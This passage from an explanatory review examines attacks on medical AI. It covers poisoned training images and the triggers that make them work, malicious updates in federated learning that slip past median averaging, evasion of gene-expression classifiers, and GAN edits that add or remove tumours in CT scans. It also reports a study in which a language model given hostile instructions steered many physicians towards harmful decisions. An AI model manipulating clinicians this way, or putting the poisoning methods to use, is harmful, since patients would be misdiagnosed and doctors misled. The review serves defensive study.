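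Souly and colleagues provide good support for the claim in language models, but the evidence for image classifiers is much thinner. Abtahi and colleagues say that an attacker needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether a network is trained on 10,000 images or a million, citing a single 2019 paper. Their evidence table says the tests used standard collections of everyday photographs and "some medical imaging datasets", but it doesn't give separate results for the medical ones. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the table cites a 2018 paper, which predates them by two years. A supplement lists further studies that may fill some of these gaps.

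The example that opens their paper is also flawed. In it, about 250 poisoned images among a million cause a radiology program to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. A demographic group is a poor trigger because it is not rare. If the million images include 5,000 correctly labelled cancers from those groups, the program also trains on 5,000 examples that contradict the 250 poisoned ones. The number of poisoned images needed should stay nearly constant only if the attacker also adds something that almost never appears in honest images, such as an unusual mark. But then the program would miss cancers only in images with that mark, which somebody would have to add.

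In many laboratories the dispute hardly matters, because the training sets are small. The urine network in Rome, for example, had only about 286 contaminated samples to learn from. An attacker who relabelled 250 of them as negative would have corrupted nearly the whole category, which is severe by either measure. A trigger would also be harder to hide in the network's two inputs than in a scan with thousands of pixels.

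Researchers could settle the question for images by training the same diagnostic classifier on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million scans, adding the same number of poisoned scans each time, and counting how many diseased patients it labels healthy when the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues ran experiments with this design, but only on text. Until someone reports such a test on medical scans, 100 to 500 is a reasonable figure for planning defences but a poor predictor of whether an attack on a particular classifier would succeed.

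The rest of Abtahi and colleagues' analysis consists of eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, an insider corrupts the images that a hospital uses to retrain its pneumonia detector. In another, people pose as patients and recite scripted histories, which an automatic note-taker then enters into the records. Others concern organ allocation and a supplier whose model reaches up to 200 institutions. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium in five scenarios and low in three. They rate none as high because they reserve that rating for scenarios with direct support from studies relevant to health care.

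Their detection delays are also estimates based on expert judgement, ranging from three to six months for a corrupted scheduling program to three to five years for organ allocation, where outcomes take years to appear. The common range is 6 to 12 months in the paper's abstract, but often 12 to 24 months or more in its conclusion. The reasoning behind the delays is sound enough, because if a classifier starts to miss disease in a group that already gets worse care, staff may blame the existing inequality. But nobody has timed the discovery of a real attack of this kind, so the estimates shouldn't go into a risk calculation as if they were measurements.

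### Training across hospitals

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared classifier without pooling their patients' data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines them, usually by averaging, and sends the result back for another round.

Averaging classifiers across hospitals reduces the effect of flipped labels at any one of them. Suppose ten hospitals each train the one-number classifier and send in their thresholds to be averaged. Nine send 5, and the tenth, where someone has relabelled a fifth of the contaminated samples as clean, sends 5.83. The average is 5.08. However, an attacker who controls the tenth hospital's computers can send any number, regardless of the hospital's data. Sending 13.33 raises the average to 5.83 for all ten hospitals.

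A server that took the median instead would ignore the 13.33 and stay at 5. Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers can get around such rules by keeping their changes within the range that honest hospitals produce. Staying within that range limits how far they can move the threshold in a single round, but a real network has millions of weights, and small shifts in many of them can add up, as small changes to pixels do in an evasion attack.

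Abtahi and colleagues call federated learning a "risk amplifier". In one respect it is no worse than pooling data, because a fault learned from pooled data also reaches every hospital that uses the model. In their table, they list a success rate of at least 60% for attacks on federated training with 250 poisoned samples, but they base this on the same paper about fine-tuning language models that they cite for ordinary training. They again use a hypothetical scenario, in which one corrupted hospital makes a shared classifier miss rare cancers at all the others.

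Federated learning does change who can look at the data. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned. That is 1.25% of the hospital's samples but only 0.025% of the million in the whole project. If an expert could recognise a poisoned sample on sight, checking about 240 of the hospital's samples at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the whole project would take about 12,000 checks for the same chance. If the data were pooled, a central team that suspected one hospital could check those 240 samples itself, but in a federated project it has to ask the hospital, and the person who answers may be the one who changed the labels.

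## How can corrupted reference data mislead biomedical research?

Errors in a reference database can make software find bacteria that are not in a patient's tumour, or miss bacteria in a specimen. Such errors affected a study of cancer and microbes that *Nature* published in 2020 and retracted in 2024. They spread from a public database into a table of counts, then into a set of classifiers, and then into the work of other groups who trusted the table. The study's critics describe mistakes, not sabotage, but an attacker's false data could spread the same way.

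### Shrimp viruses in human tumours

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* that microbial DNA could reveal which cancer a patient had. They searched The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US collection of sequence data from tumours, healthy tissue and blood, and trained classifiers on the microbes they found. According to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), the 17,625 samples covered 33 types of cancer. The classifiers could tell each of 32 of these types from all the others, mostly with 95 to 100% accuracy, and further classifiers separated tumours from healthy tissue. Poore and colleagues also used microbial DNA in blood plasma to tell 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma, and suggested exploring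 the method as a diagnostic tool.

Some of the microbes that the classifiers relied on were odd. The most important input to the classifier for adrenal cancer was a genus (a group of related species) of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reports that the classifier for cervical cancer relied most on a grapevine virus, and the one for prostate cancer on a microbe from hot vents on the sea floor. The classifier for liver cancer made more sense, since its top input was the genus that includes the hepatitis B virus. Strange inputs don't prove that a classifier is wrong, but they gave the critics a reason to check the underlying counts.

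### How human DNA counted as bacteria

A sequencing machine produces millions of "reads", short stretches of DNA that software must identify. In a tumour sample, nearly all of them are human. TCGA had already compared its reads with a human reference genome, so Poore and colleagues looked for microbes among the reads that hadn't matched. But human reads can also fail to match. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from 1,255 samples with a newer, more complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the type of cancer.

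Poore and colleagues used a program called Kraken to compare the leftover reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes. Kraken assigns a read to a microbe if they share an exact stretch of at least 31 DNA letters. Many of the genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read that matched one of those pieces had no better match, and Kraken counted it as bacterial.

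The table shows the average number of reads per sample for the three genera that the original study found most often in bladder cancer samples.

| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The recount used both a stricter filter for human reads and a cleaner database, so the table can't separate their effects. Gihawi and colleagues tested the database's effect more directly on a single bladder tumour. They compared the reads left by the older filter with every *Streptococcus* genome public in 2016, including drafts. About 1.43 million read pairs matched, and 98% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, the *Streptococcus* count fell to 10,792.

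Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), who include most of the original authors, dispute that the database was to blame. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, they report finding human sequence in only about 1% of the database's genomes and about 0.0006% of its DNA letters. But the harm depends on how many human reads match the stray pieces, and these percentages are a poor guide to that number. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that the stray pieces are mostly repeats, sequences that occur in many copies throughout the human genome. To use invented numbers, if 1% of 2 million leftover human reads come from one repeat, a single stray copy of it in one bacterium's genome can match 20,000 reads.

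The same problem affects a simulation in the defence. Sepich-Poore and colleagues put purely human reads through the second method that the original study had used as a check, and it misclassified only about 30 in every million as microbial. But the breast cancer samples that Gihawi and colleagues downloaded averaged about 1.4 billion reads each, so that rate would produce some 40,000 false microbial reads per sample, far more than the recount found for most genera.

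Sepich-Poore and colleagues also point out that the newer human genome did not exist when they did the original work, and that filtering with it explains much of the drop in the counts. This is a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but the original counts are still wrong, because reads that a later reference identifies as human were also human in 2020. An older human genome would also have helped if the original database had included one. The database that Gihawi and colleagues used included one, and Kraken matched another 175,000 reads per bladder sample to human DNA even after the stricter filter.

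### A tag for each cancer

Sequencing centres differ in their machines and methods, so researchers often "normalise" counts, adjusting them to make samples from different centres comparable. The classifiers in this study used normalised counts instead of raw ones. The normalisation gave many cancer types distinctive values, even for microbes that nobody had found in any of the samples.

Suppose no sample contains the microbe. The program replaces each zero with a small positive number, because it uses logarithms and zero has none, and then adjusts the result according to the centre that sequenced the sample.

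| Samples | Centre | Reads from the microbe | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 adrenal cancers | A | 0 | 3.08 |
| 100 bladder cancers | B | 0 | 3.11 |
| 100 kidney cancers | C | 0 | 3.14 |

A classifier with cut-offs at 3.10 and 3.12 labels all 300 samples correctly. But it separates the samples by centre, so it will fail when a centre sequences a different cancer. If centre B sequences an adrenal cancer, the value is 3.11 and the classifier labels it bladder cancer. If all the healthy samples in the training set had come from a centre D, with a value of 3.05, the classifier would mistake a tumour later sequenced there for a healthy sample.

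The shrimp virus followed this pattern. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from it, and the remaining one had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the same value, 3.078874655. A rule that selected every sample at or below that value would therefore pick out 90% of the adrenal cancers and only 77 other samples. In reply to earlier criticism, the original authors had said that a difference of 0.006 in the normalised values was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answer that a classifier can build a rule on a difference of any size, and this one evidently used the small difference, because the virus was by far its most important input.

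To test how much a classifier could learn from normalisation alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. They then ran the original study's code on the normalised values. The resulting 32 classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of them did at least as well as the published ones on a measure that combines the two. Because the raw counts were all zero, the classifiers could only have learned from differences that normalisation introduced.

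How the tags got in is less clear. Sepich-Poore and colleagues say that the normalisation program never received the cancer types, but it may not have needed them. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer found that sequencing centre and cancer type were closely linked in these data, so adjusting for the centre could mark the cancer as well, as in the invented table. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024) says that the study's own code had marked 58 microbes, including the shrimp virus, for removal before normalisation, but that they stayed in by mistake. He posted a program so that others could check this, but his claim has not been peer reviewed.

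One of the criticisms is weaker because it relies on overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of a classifier when one answer is rare. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer object that only five of the 33 classifiers trained on the most strictly cleaned data were significantly more accurate than always giving the more common answer. Adrenal cancers, for example, made up only 79 of about 18,000 samples.

### The original authors' reply

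In the defence's best argument, Sepich-Poore and colleagues split the data by sequencing centre and trained separate classifiers on the raw and the normalised counts from each. A tag for the centre can't help a classifier when all its samples come from that centre. The two sets of classifiers performed equally well and relied on similar microbes, so the cancer types already differed in the raw data.

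That result is compatible with the test on the empty table. The normalisation could have added a false signal to data that already contained another signal, which might have come from human reads. To rule out human reads as the source, Sepich-Poore and colleagues dropped all 145 genera that had any genome in the database containing human sequence, and the classifiers did about as well as before. They also filtered TCGA again with several newer human genomes, applied the critics' software and database, and still found differences between cancer types at every centre they analysed.

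Their controls are less convincing. Shuffling the cancer labels or the counts would have lowered accuracy whether the classifiers relied on microbes or on tags, because shuffling also breaks the link between a cancer and its tag. They nevertheless take the drop in accuracy they saw as evidence against a false signal.

Samples of different cancer types could also differ because microbes got into them during surgery, storage or sequencing. If one hospital collected many of the kidney tumours, the bacteria on its staff's hands and in its chemicals could be mistaken for a sign of kidney cancer. Analysing each sequencing centre's data separately would not prevent this mistake, because the bacteria would have entered the tissue before the centre received it.

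The defence itself contains some evidence for this explanation. Much of TCGA consists of RNA, which the laboratories captured by a long tail that human messenger RNA has and bacterial RNA lacks, so Ge and colleagues conclude that any bacterial reads in those samples are almost certainly contamination. Yet Sepich-Poore and colleagues could use the microbes detected in RNA samples to distinguish cancer types about as well as those detected in DNA samples, with average balanced accuracies of 79% and 77% respectively. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different numbers of cancer types. Still, if Ge and colleagues are right about RNA, contaminated samples and counting errors are enough to produce a classifier that appears to have found a tumour's own bacteria.

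### Retractions and recounts

*Nature* retracted the study in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The retraction notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, says that expert reviewers had considered the criticisms and the replies. It also says that some of the findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. Rob Knight, who led the research, said through his university that the retraction was warranted but that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and it had been key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

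More than a dozen studies had also built on the data. Both mistakes were already in the tables, so these studies could get wrong results without repeating either one. For example, one group used the normalised values to predict survival in breast cancer, and its list of 94 genera included one that lives in deep-sea vents. Gihawi and colleagues found no reads from that genus in their recount.

In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew a 2022 study that had used the data to predict survival and drug response, after they repeated the analysis with an updated method and could not reproduce their results. The journal *iMeta* published an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) about a study of bacteria and survival in adrenal cancer while its authors reanalysed their data. After Nature's retraction, each group or journal still had to check whether its own result depended on the faulty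 tables.

Ge and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 critique, then recounted the microbes in all 5,734 TCGA samples with whole-genome DNA data, covering 25 cancer types. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high, and 5% were more than 9,000 times too high. The stricter method can still detect a microbe that is really there. Human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, produced more than 1,000 reads in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, but in only one of 66 other samples from the same group. Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers, and they suspect that most of the species they detected most often came from the people and laboratories that had handled the samples. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, appeared in 4,440 samples.

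Their recount also found the same kind of error in a second study, which had linked fungi to cancer. Most of its counts roughly agreed with theirs, but a few of the highest were badly wrong. In one lung tumour, the fungal study had reported 302,882 reads from a yeast called *Trichosporon asahii*. When Ge and colleagues compared all the reads from that tumour with the yeast's reference genome, about 12.2 million matched, and all but 18 of them matched the same stretch of 58 letters. That stretch was part of a synthetic sequence that laboratories add to samples so that a sequencing machine can process them, and it had ended up in the yeast's published genome. In another sample, the reads attributed to a skin fungus matched two pieces of human DNA in the fungus's published genome. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the database, removed those two pieces in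 December 2023.

Ge and colleagues say the link between fungi and cancer may be considerably weaker with corrected counts, but these findings don't disprove it.

Their study has since appeared in *Science Translational Medicine*. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* quotes the study's senior author, Steven Salzberg, as saying that the team found no associations between microbiomes and many types of cancer. Salzberg's laboratory also developed Kraken and led the 2023 critique, so a recount by an unconnected group would be valuable. Other researchers have become more cautious. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review by Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues, treats bacterial patterns in the stool of bowel cancer patients as fairly solid, because several groups have replicated them, but regards traces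 of microbes inside tumours as much less certain. A few thousand human reads misassigned to bacteria make little difference in stool, which is full of bacteria, but in a tumour they can outnumber the real bacterial reads.

### How a database error can hide a microbe

Database errors made microbes appear in the cancer studies, but they can also hide a microbe, so a contaminated sample could pass as clean. *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases* (Dumitras and Pop, 2026) describes a possible case. Many tests for infection begin by comparing the DNA in a specimen with human sequences and discarding whatever matches. Researchers have found extensive contamination with *Mycoplasma*, a genus of very small bacteria, in published human genome data. If a laboratory uses contaminated data for this step, the software may discard DNA from the bacteria that the test is meant to detect.

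Suppose a specimen yields 1,000 *Mycoplasma* reads and the test flags anything above 200. If the supposedly human data include sequences that match 900 of those reads, those reads are removed as human, leaving only 100, and the specimen passes as clean. Dumitras and Pop present this as a potential error and don't report a patient whose infection a test missed this way.

In the cancer studies, stricter removal of human reads would have prevented most of the false bacteria, and Sepich-Poore and colleagues later filtered their data with a collection of human genomes. But each genome added to the filter could bring in microbial DNA mislabelled as human. To avoid both errors, a laboratory has to check the human sequences for microbial DNA as carefully as it checks the microbial sequences for human DNA.

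Dumitras and Pop compare the *Mycoplasma* error to clean-label poisoning because the records are correctly labelled as human but their contents are faulty. Their example of an error that resembles label flipping is *Gemmiger formicilis*, a gut bacterium first described in 1975. NCBI's database received a sequence from one of the bacterium's genes in 2008, and around 2012 or 2013 the entry acquired a wrong label that placed the bacterium in a distantly related group, the alphaproteobacteria. Other databases copied the label, and scientists at conferences began to remark on how many alphaproteobacteria there were in human stool.

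Somebody corrected the error before it affected any published results, but in April 2026 Dumitras and Pop found the outdated classification still online, on a US government site that lists species names. A scientist who doubted the label and checked a second database might have found the same classification there and taken the agreement as confirmation, even though databases that copy from each other are not independent sources.

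Such an error can be hard to trace because many records don't include their origin. Dumitras and Pop quote an estimate that, for microbes that matter to biodefence, about 60% of genomic records lacked information on the microbe's source and 18% named the wrong species or strain type. They expect the records for other organisms, which are generally less well studied, to be worse. They also say that nobody knows whether the public databases would detect a deliberately altered sequence on submission.

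### Deliberate changes to gene-expression data

Researchers have also altered genomic data on purpose to test how classifiers respond. In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) did this with gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a sample. They trained five kinds of classifier on two tasks. One was to distinguish cancer from normal tissue in 18,673 samples, mostly from TCGA and related projects. The other was to distinguish the lung cells of people who had died of COVID-19 from those of other people. None of these classifiers was a product in clinical use.

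In this evasion attack on a table of numbers, the attacker identifies the genes that most influence the classifier and moves their values towards those of a sample it already misclassifies. The altered sample then looks like one of the classifier's natural mistakes. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's internal weights, but must be able to submit samples to it and have a dataset like the one it was trained on.

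The attack worked on all five kinds of classifier, but most of the damage came only after Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi had altered more than about 400 gene values per sample. This is consistent with how evasion attacks work, since an expression profile contains thousands of values, like an image, while a blood count contains only a few. Changing so many values is practical only for someone who can rewrite a data file, and nobody could do it by handling the specimen.

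To test how noticeable their attack was, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi treated each dataset as a signal, as an engineer might treat a sound recording, and compared its frequencies before and after the attack on a scale where 1 means identical. On the cancer data, random changes scored close to 0 and their attack scored about 0.9. The scores for false negatives alone, the diseased samples that passed as healthy, were lower for every classifier on both datasets, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.71 on the cancer data. They describe their attack as hard to detect, but by their own measure it was easiest to detect when it made diseased samples pass as healthy.

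The cancer task has a weakness similar to the problem with the tags in the microbiome study. TCGA contains few normal samples, so the researchers added normal tissue from GTEx, a separate project on people without cancer. Many of the normal samples therefore came from different laboratories than the tumours. Unless the processing removed that difference completely, the classifiers may have learned partly to tell one project from the other, and the attack may have worked partly by making a sample from one project resemble samples from the other. The results would then be weaker evidence of how easily someone could disguise a tumour from a classifier that had learned to recognise cancer itself.

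Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also built a program that generated 1,000 false samples in about 45 seconds. They warn that anyone can download most public genomic datasets, alter them and upload them again without verification, and that others might then train classifiers on the altered copy. However, the false samples scored only 0.55 and 0.41 for structural similarity to real ones, and the main results do not include a classifier trained on them, so the experiment does not show that false data would corrupt a classifier or get past a careful user.

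The microbiome study is better evidence for the second half of the warning. More than a dozen groups used its tables without noticing that a shrimp virus had become a marker of adrenal cancer. Gihawi and colleagues could prove the error because Poore and colleagues had published their code and their raw counts alongside the normalised values. Someone who uploaded an altered dataset would have good reason to leave out the raw counts.

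## Would a clinician notice?

In experiments, doctors have usually failed to notice when software removed a tumour from a scan, or when an AI assistant steered them towards a harmful decision. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor's review will catch a corrupted input or a wrong answer.

A doctor checking a result may have to spot an altered image, disagree with software that has misread a genuine one, or doubt a bare number, such as a haemoglobin of 8.0, with no image to examine. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, similarly distinguishes programs that misread real images from images that are synthetic.

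Evasion attacks that change each pixel slightly leave the tumour visible on the scan. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that a radiologist may easily catch such an attack, because the software's answer will not match the image. They consider attacks that change the anatomy in the image harder to catch, because these can mislead both the software and the radiologist.

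### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one makes fake images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The software blanks out the middle of a small cube of the scan and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on scans with large nodules, adds a nodule that looks cancerous, while the other, trained on scans with only tiny harmless nodules, fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy.

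The researchers asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 complete scans. The software had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. Of the remaining 20, ten showed real cancers and ten were healthy. The radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study. The researchers then told them about the attack and asked them to look for fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans, half of them altered. The table shows how often the alterations fooled the radiologists.

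| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

The paper's figures are inconsistent. It also gives success rates of 70% and 90% after the warning. Those rates would fit if the researchers had included the screening program described below in the average, as a fourth reader that the attack always fooled. In the detailed results for removals before the warning, radiologists called the patient healthy in 81 of 90 readings, which is 90% rather than 94%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion. On the scans with real cancers, the same radiologists missed the disease in only 1 of 30 readings.

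The warning made the radiologists better at recognising added tumours but did little for removed ones. Each percentage after the warning rests on only 15 readings, so the fall from 94% to 87% could easily be chance. When the researchers counted individual nodules, the radiologists had recognised 2 of 30 removals and reported 5 where the software had removed nothing. A suspicious reader can examine an added tumour, but after a removal has to find fault with a patch of ordinary-looking lung. According to *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), each alteration changes at most 1/256 of the pixels in a slice. The 80 scans averaged about 224 slices, and the radiologists spent roughly ten minutes on each scan, or less than three seconds per slice.

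Before the warning, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a cancer from a scan. In another case, the attack failed because the noise that the software adds to hide its changes looked like a different type of cancer.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested a screening program that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. It also passed as healthy 26 of the 30 patients (87%) whose tumours had been removed from the scans, about as many as the radiologists did. The researchers say that the attack fooled the program every time, but their detailed results show that it flagged the other 4 patients. A hospital that used the program to double-check its radiologists would have gained very little, because both were reading the same false scan.

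Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The paper contrasts this with the near-perfect success of its own method, a GAN, before the warning. Because this radiologist knew that some scans were fake, the GAN's 60% success rate after the warning is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the GAN.

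Mirsky and colleagues tested a small sample of three radiologists. They argue that a larger sample would probably not have changed the results, because the three largely agreed on their diagnoses. But radiologists who agree on what a scan shows can still differ in how well they spot forgeries, and the mammography study found that this ability varies a great deal.

All the altered scans came from a public research collection, so no patient was at risk. In a separate covert security test, the researchers intercepted and altered CT scans inside a working hospital's network.

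### What training did for mammogram readers

Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in mammograms, then used GANs to erase the cancer from positive images and insert cancer into negative ones. Among images the classifier had originally got right, the altered versions fooled it in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%). Erasing cancers, the more dangerous change, fooled it more often (42 of 44 images, 95.5%) than inserting them (209 of 319, 65.5%). The classifier was a research model and not very sensitive, since it had missed 30 of the 74 unaltered cancers.

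The researchers then asked five breast radiologists to say whether each of 436 images was real, without making a diagnosis. About half were fake. The radiologists next studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and then took a similar test with new images.

| Experience | Fakes spotted, before training | Fakes spotted, after training | Real images recognised, before training | Real images recognised, after training |
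|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Two radiologists spotted more fakes after training, but only one of them had become better at telling fakes from real images. The reader with 13 years of experience had just become more suspicious. She also recognised far fewer real images, so her overall accuracy stayed almost the same (58% before and 57% after). The reader with 12 years of experience rejected few real images, and her accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The least experienced reader got worse. Taking longer didn't seem to help, since the two readers who spent the most time on the tests were the least accurate.

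For erased cancers alone, detection ranged from 24% to 68% before training and from 22% to 84% afterwards. Each test had fewer than 40 of these images, so a difference of ten percentage points is about four images.

Zhou and colleagues expect hospitals to tolerate some false alarms about genuine images in return for catching more fakes. That seems optimistic. In an earlier session, they showed the five radiologists 100 real mammograms without saying whether any were fake, and three failed to recognise 40% or more as real. A clinic that held back mammograms at that rate could not function. The researchers had reduced the images' resolution, which may have made them look less natural, but the radiologists had already practised on another 100 real images at the same resolution.

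### Synthetic X-rays

A forger can also make a whole X-ray with a general image generator, which takes much less skill than building a GAN. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the radiology society RSNA, describes a test of such images by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, 17 radiologists from six countries judged the quality of 154 X-rays and made diagnoses from them, unaware that ChatGPT had generated half. Seven of the radiologists (41%) noticed unprompted that some images were synthetic.

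After the researchers told them that some images were synthetic, the radiologists sorted the real images from the synthetic ones with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On a second set, in which half the images came from a program designed to generate chest X-rays, the average was 70%. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. Tordjman says the synthetic images often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs. Radiologists could learn to look for these signs, but a newer image generator might not produce them.

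Synthetic X-rays are harder to spot when the generator starts from a real one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two commercial image generators to make chest X-rays showing four conditions, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung. They made half from a written description alone and half by adding the disease to a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists identified 56% of the images made from descriptions as synthetic, but only 34% of those made from real X-rays. The radiologists also wrongly called 7.6% of the real images synthetic.

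A false-alarm rate of 7.6% would overwhelm a hospital where fakes are rare. If 100 X-rays in a million were fakes of the harder kind, radiologists would catch 34 and wrongly reject about 76,000 genuine X-rays at the rates in this study. Radiologists who expected few fakes would probably reject fewer images, but they would then miss more fakes. In the study, 80% of the images were synthetic, though the radiologists didn't know the proportion.

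Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79% of pairs for one generator and 84% for the other. Some of this improvement comes from the format, because a reader who knows that exactly one of two images is fake would guess right half the time. Still, most of the fakes evidently had visible flaws that the radiologists had overlooked when they saw the image alone.

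A hospital doesn't normally have a matching genuine image to compare with a suspect one, so the nearest equivalent is the patient's earlier scan. If a forger has substituted a completely different image, the ribs or the heart may not match, and Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to notice such a swap from earlier images and the patient's history. An edit to the patient's own scan leaves the rest of the anatomy unchanged. An earlier scan would then help mainly if it already showed the tumour, since a tumour that vanishes without treatment should puzzle any radiologist. It would not expose the removal of a tumour that had appeared since the earlier scan, and for a patient's first scan there is no earlier image to compare. None of these reader studies measured how much earlier images help.

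Practice may help people who have never seen synthetic images to recognise them. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists, none of whom had heard of GANs, did no better than chance at recognising synthetic images of blood flow in the heart. Their average accuracy rose by about 20% at the second attempt.

In most of these studies, researchers asked readers whether an image was real, a question radiologists don't ask in ordinary work. Only two groups, Mirsky and colleagues and Tordjman and colleagues, gave their readers an ordinary task first, and both found that most readers did not raise the question unprompted. Detection rates after a warning are therefore probably higher than a hospital could expect in routine work.

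### Disagreeing with a wrong answer

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors resist an assistant that tries to mislead them. The patient data were sound, so the experiment tests how well doctors oversee software, not whether they notice corrupted data. The paper is a preprint from October 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

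The researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with experience in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases with help from a language model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful. The physicians didn't know about the instructions.

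| | Aligned assistant | Hostile assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The physicians had the true facts of each case, and the cases came from their own field. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected it was systematically steering them.

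The experiment matters for prompt injection and data poisoning because it tests the doctors who are supposed to catch a model's bad advice. Yang and colleagues used malicious system prompts to make language models recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, but did not test whether a doctor would have followed the recommendation. Barrit and colleagues provide evidence that doctors often would. However, their assistant could adapt its arguments during a conversation to pursue a harmful goal. A poisoned classifier that prints "no cancer detected" gives no arguments, so doctors might overrule it more often than these results suggest. The experiment also compares a hostile assistant with a helpful one, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without an assistant.

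A program's wrong answer can lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, a study of a commercial program, describes a physician who found a lung cancer on an X-ray but withdrew the finding because the program had missed it. The miss was an ordinary software error, not the result of an attack. The study gives this case as an example and doesn't show how common such reversals are. Overall, it found that the program helped physicians detect cancer.

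Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about a study of language models' medical advice, reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first should help them disagree with a wrong suggestion. It would not protect against an altered image, because doctors would base their own diagnosis on the same image.

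### Doubting a bare number

None of these experiments tested whether doctors doubt a false laboratory result, although that is what the ward receives from a contaminated blood sample. The best indirect evidence comes from accidents, such as those in Utah and St. Louis, where false blood counts from contaminated samples preceded apparently unnecessary transfusions. These cases suggest that doctors often act on false results, but they don't show how many other false results doctors questioned and ignored.

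A forged number looks like a real one, so a doctor can judge it only against other information, such as the patient's condition, other values in the report and earlier results. A careful doctor might suspect dilution when every value in a blood count has fallen by the same proportion, but can't notice that pattern from the haemoglobin alone.

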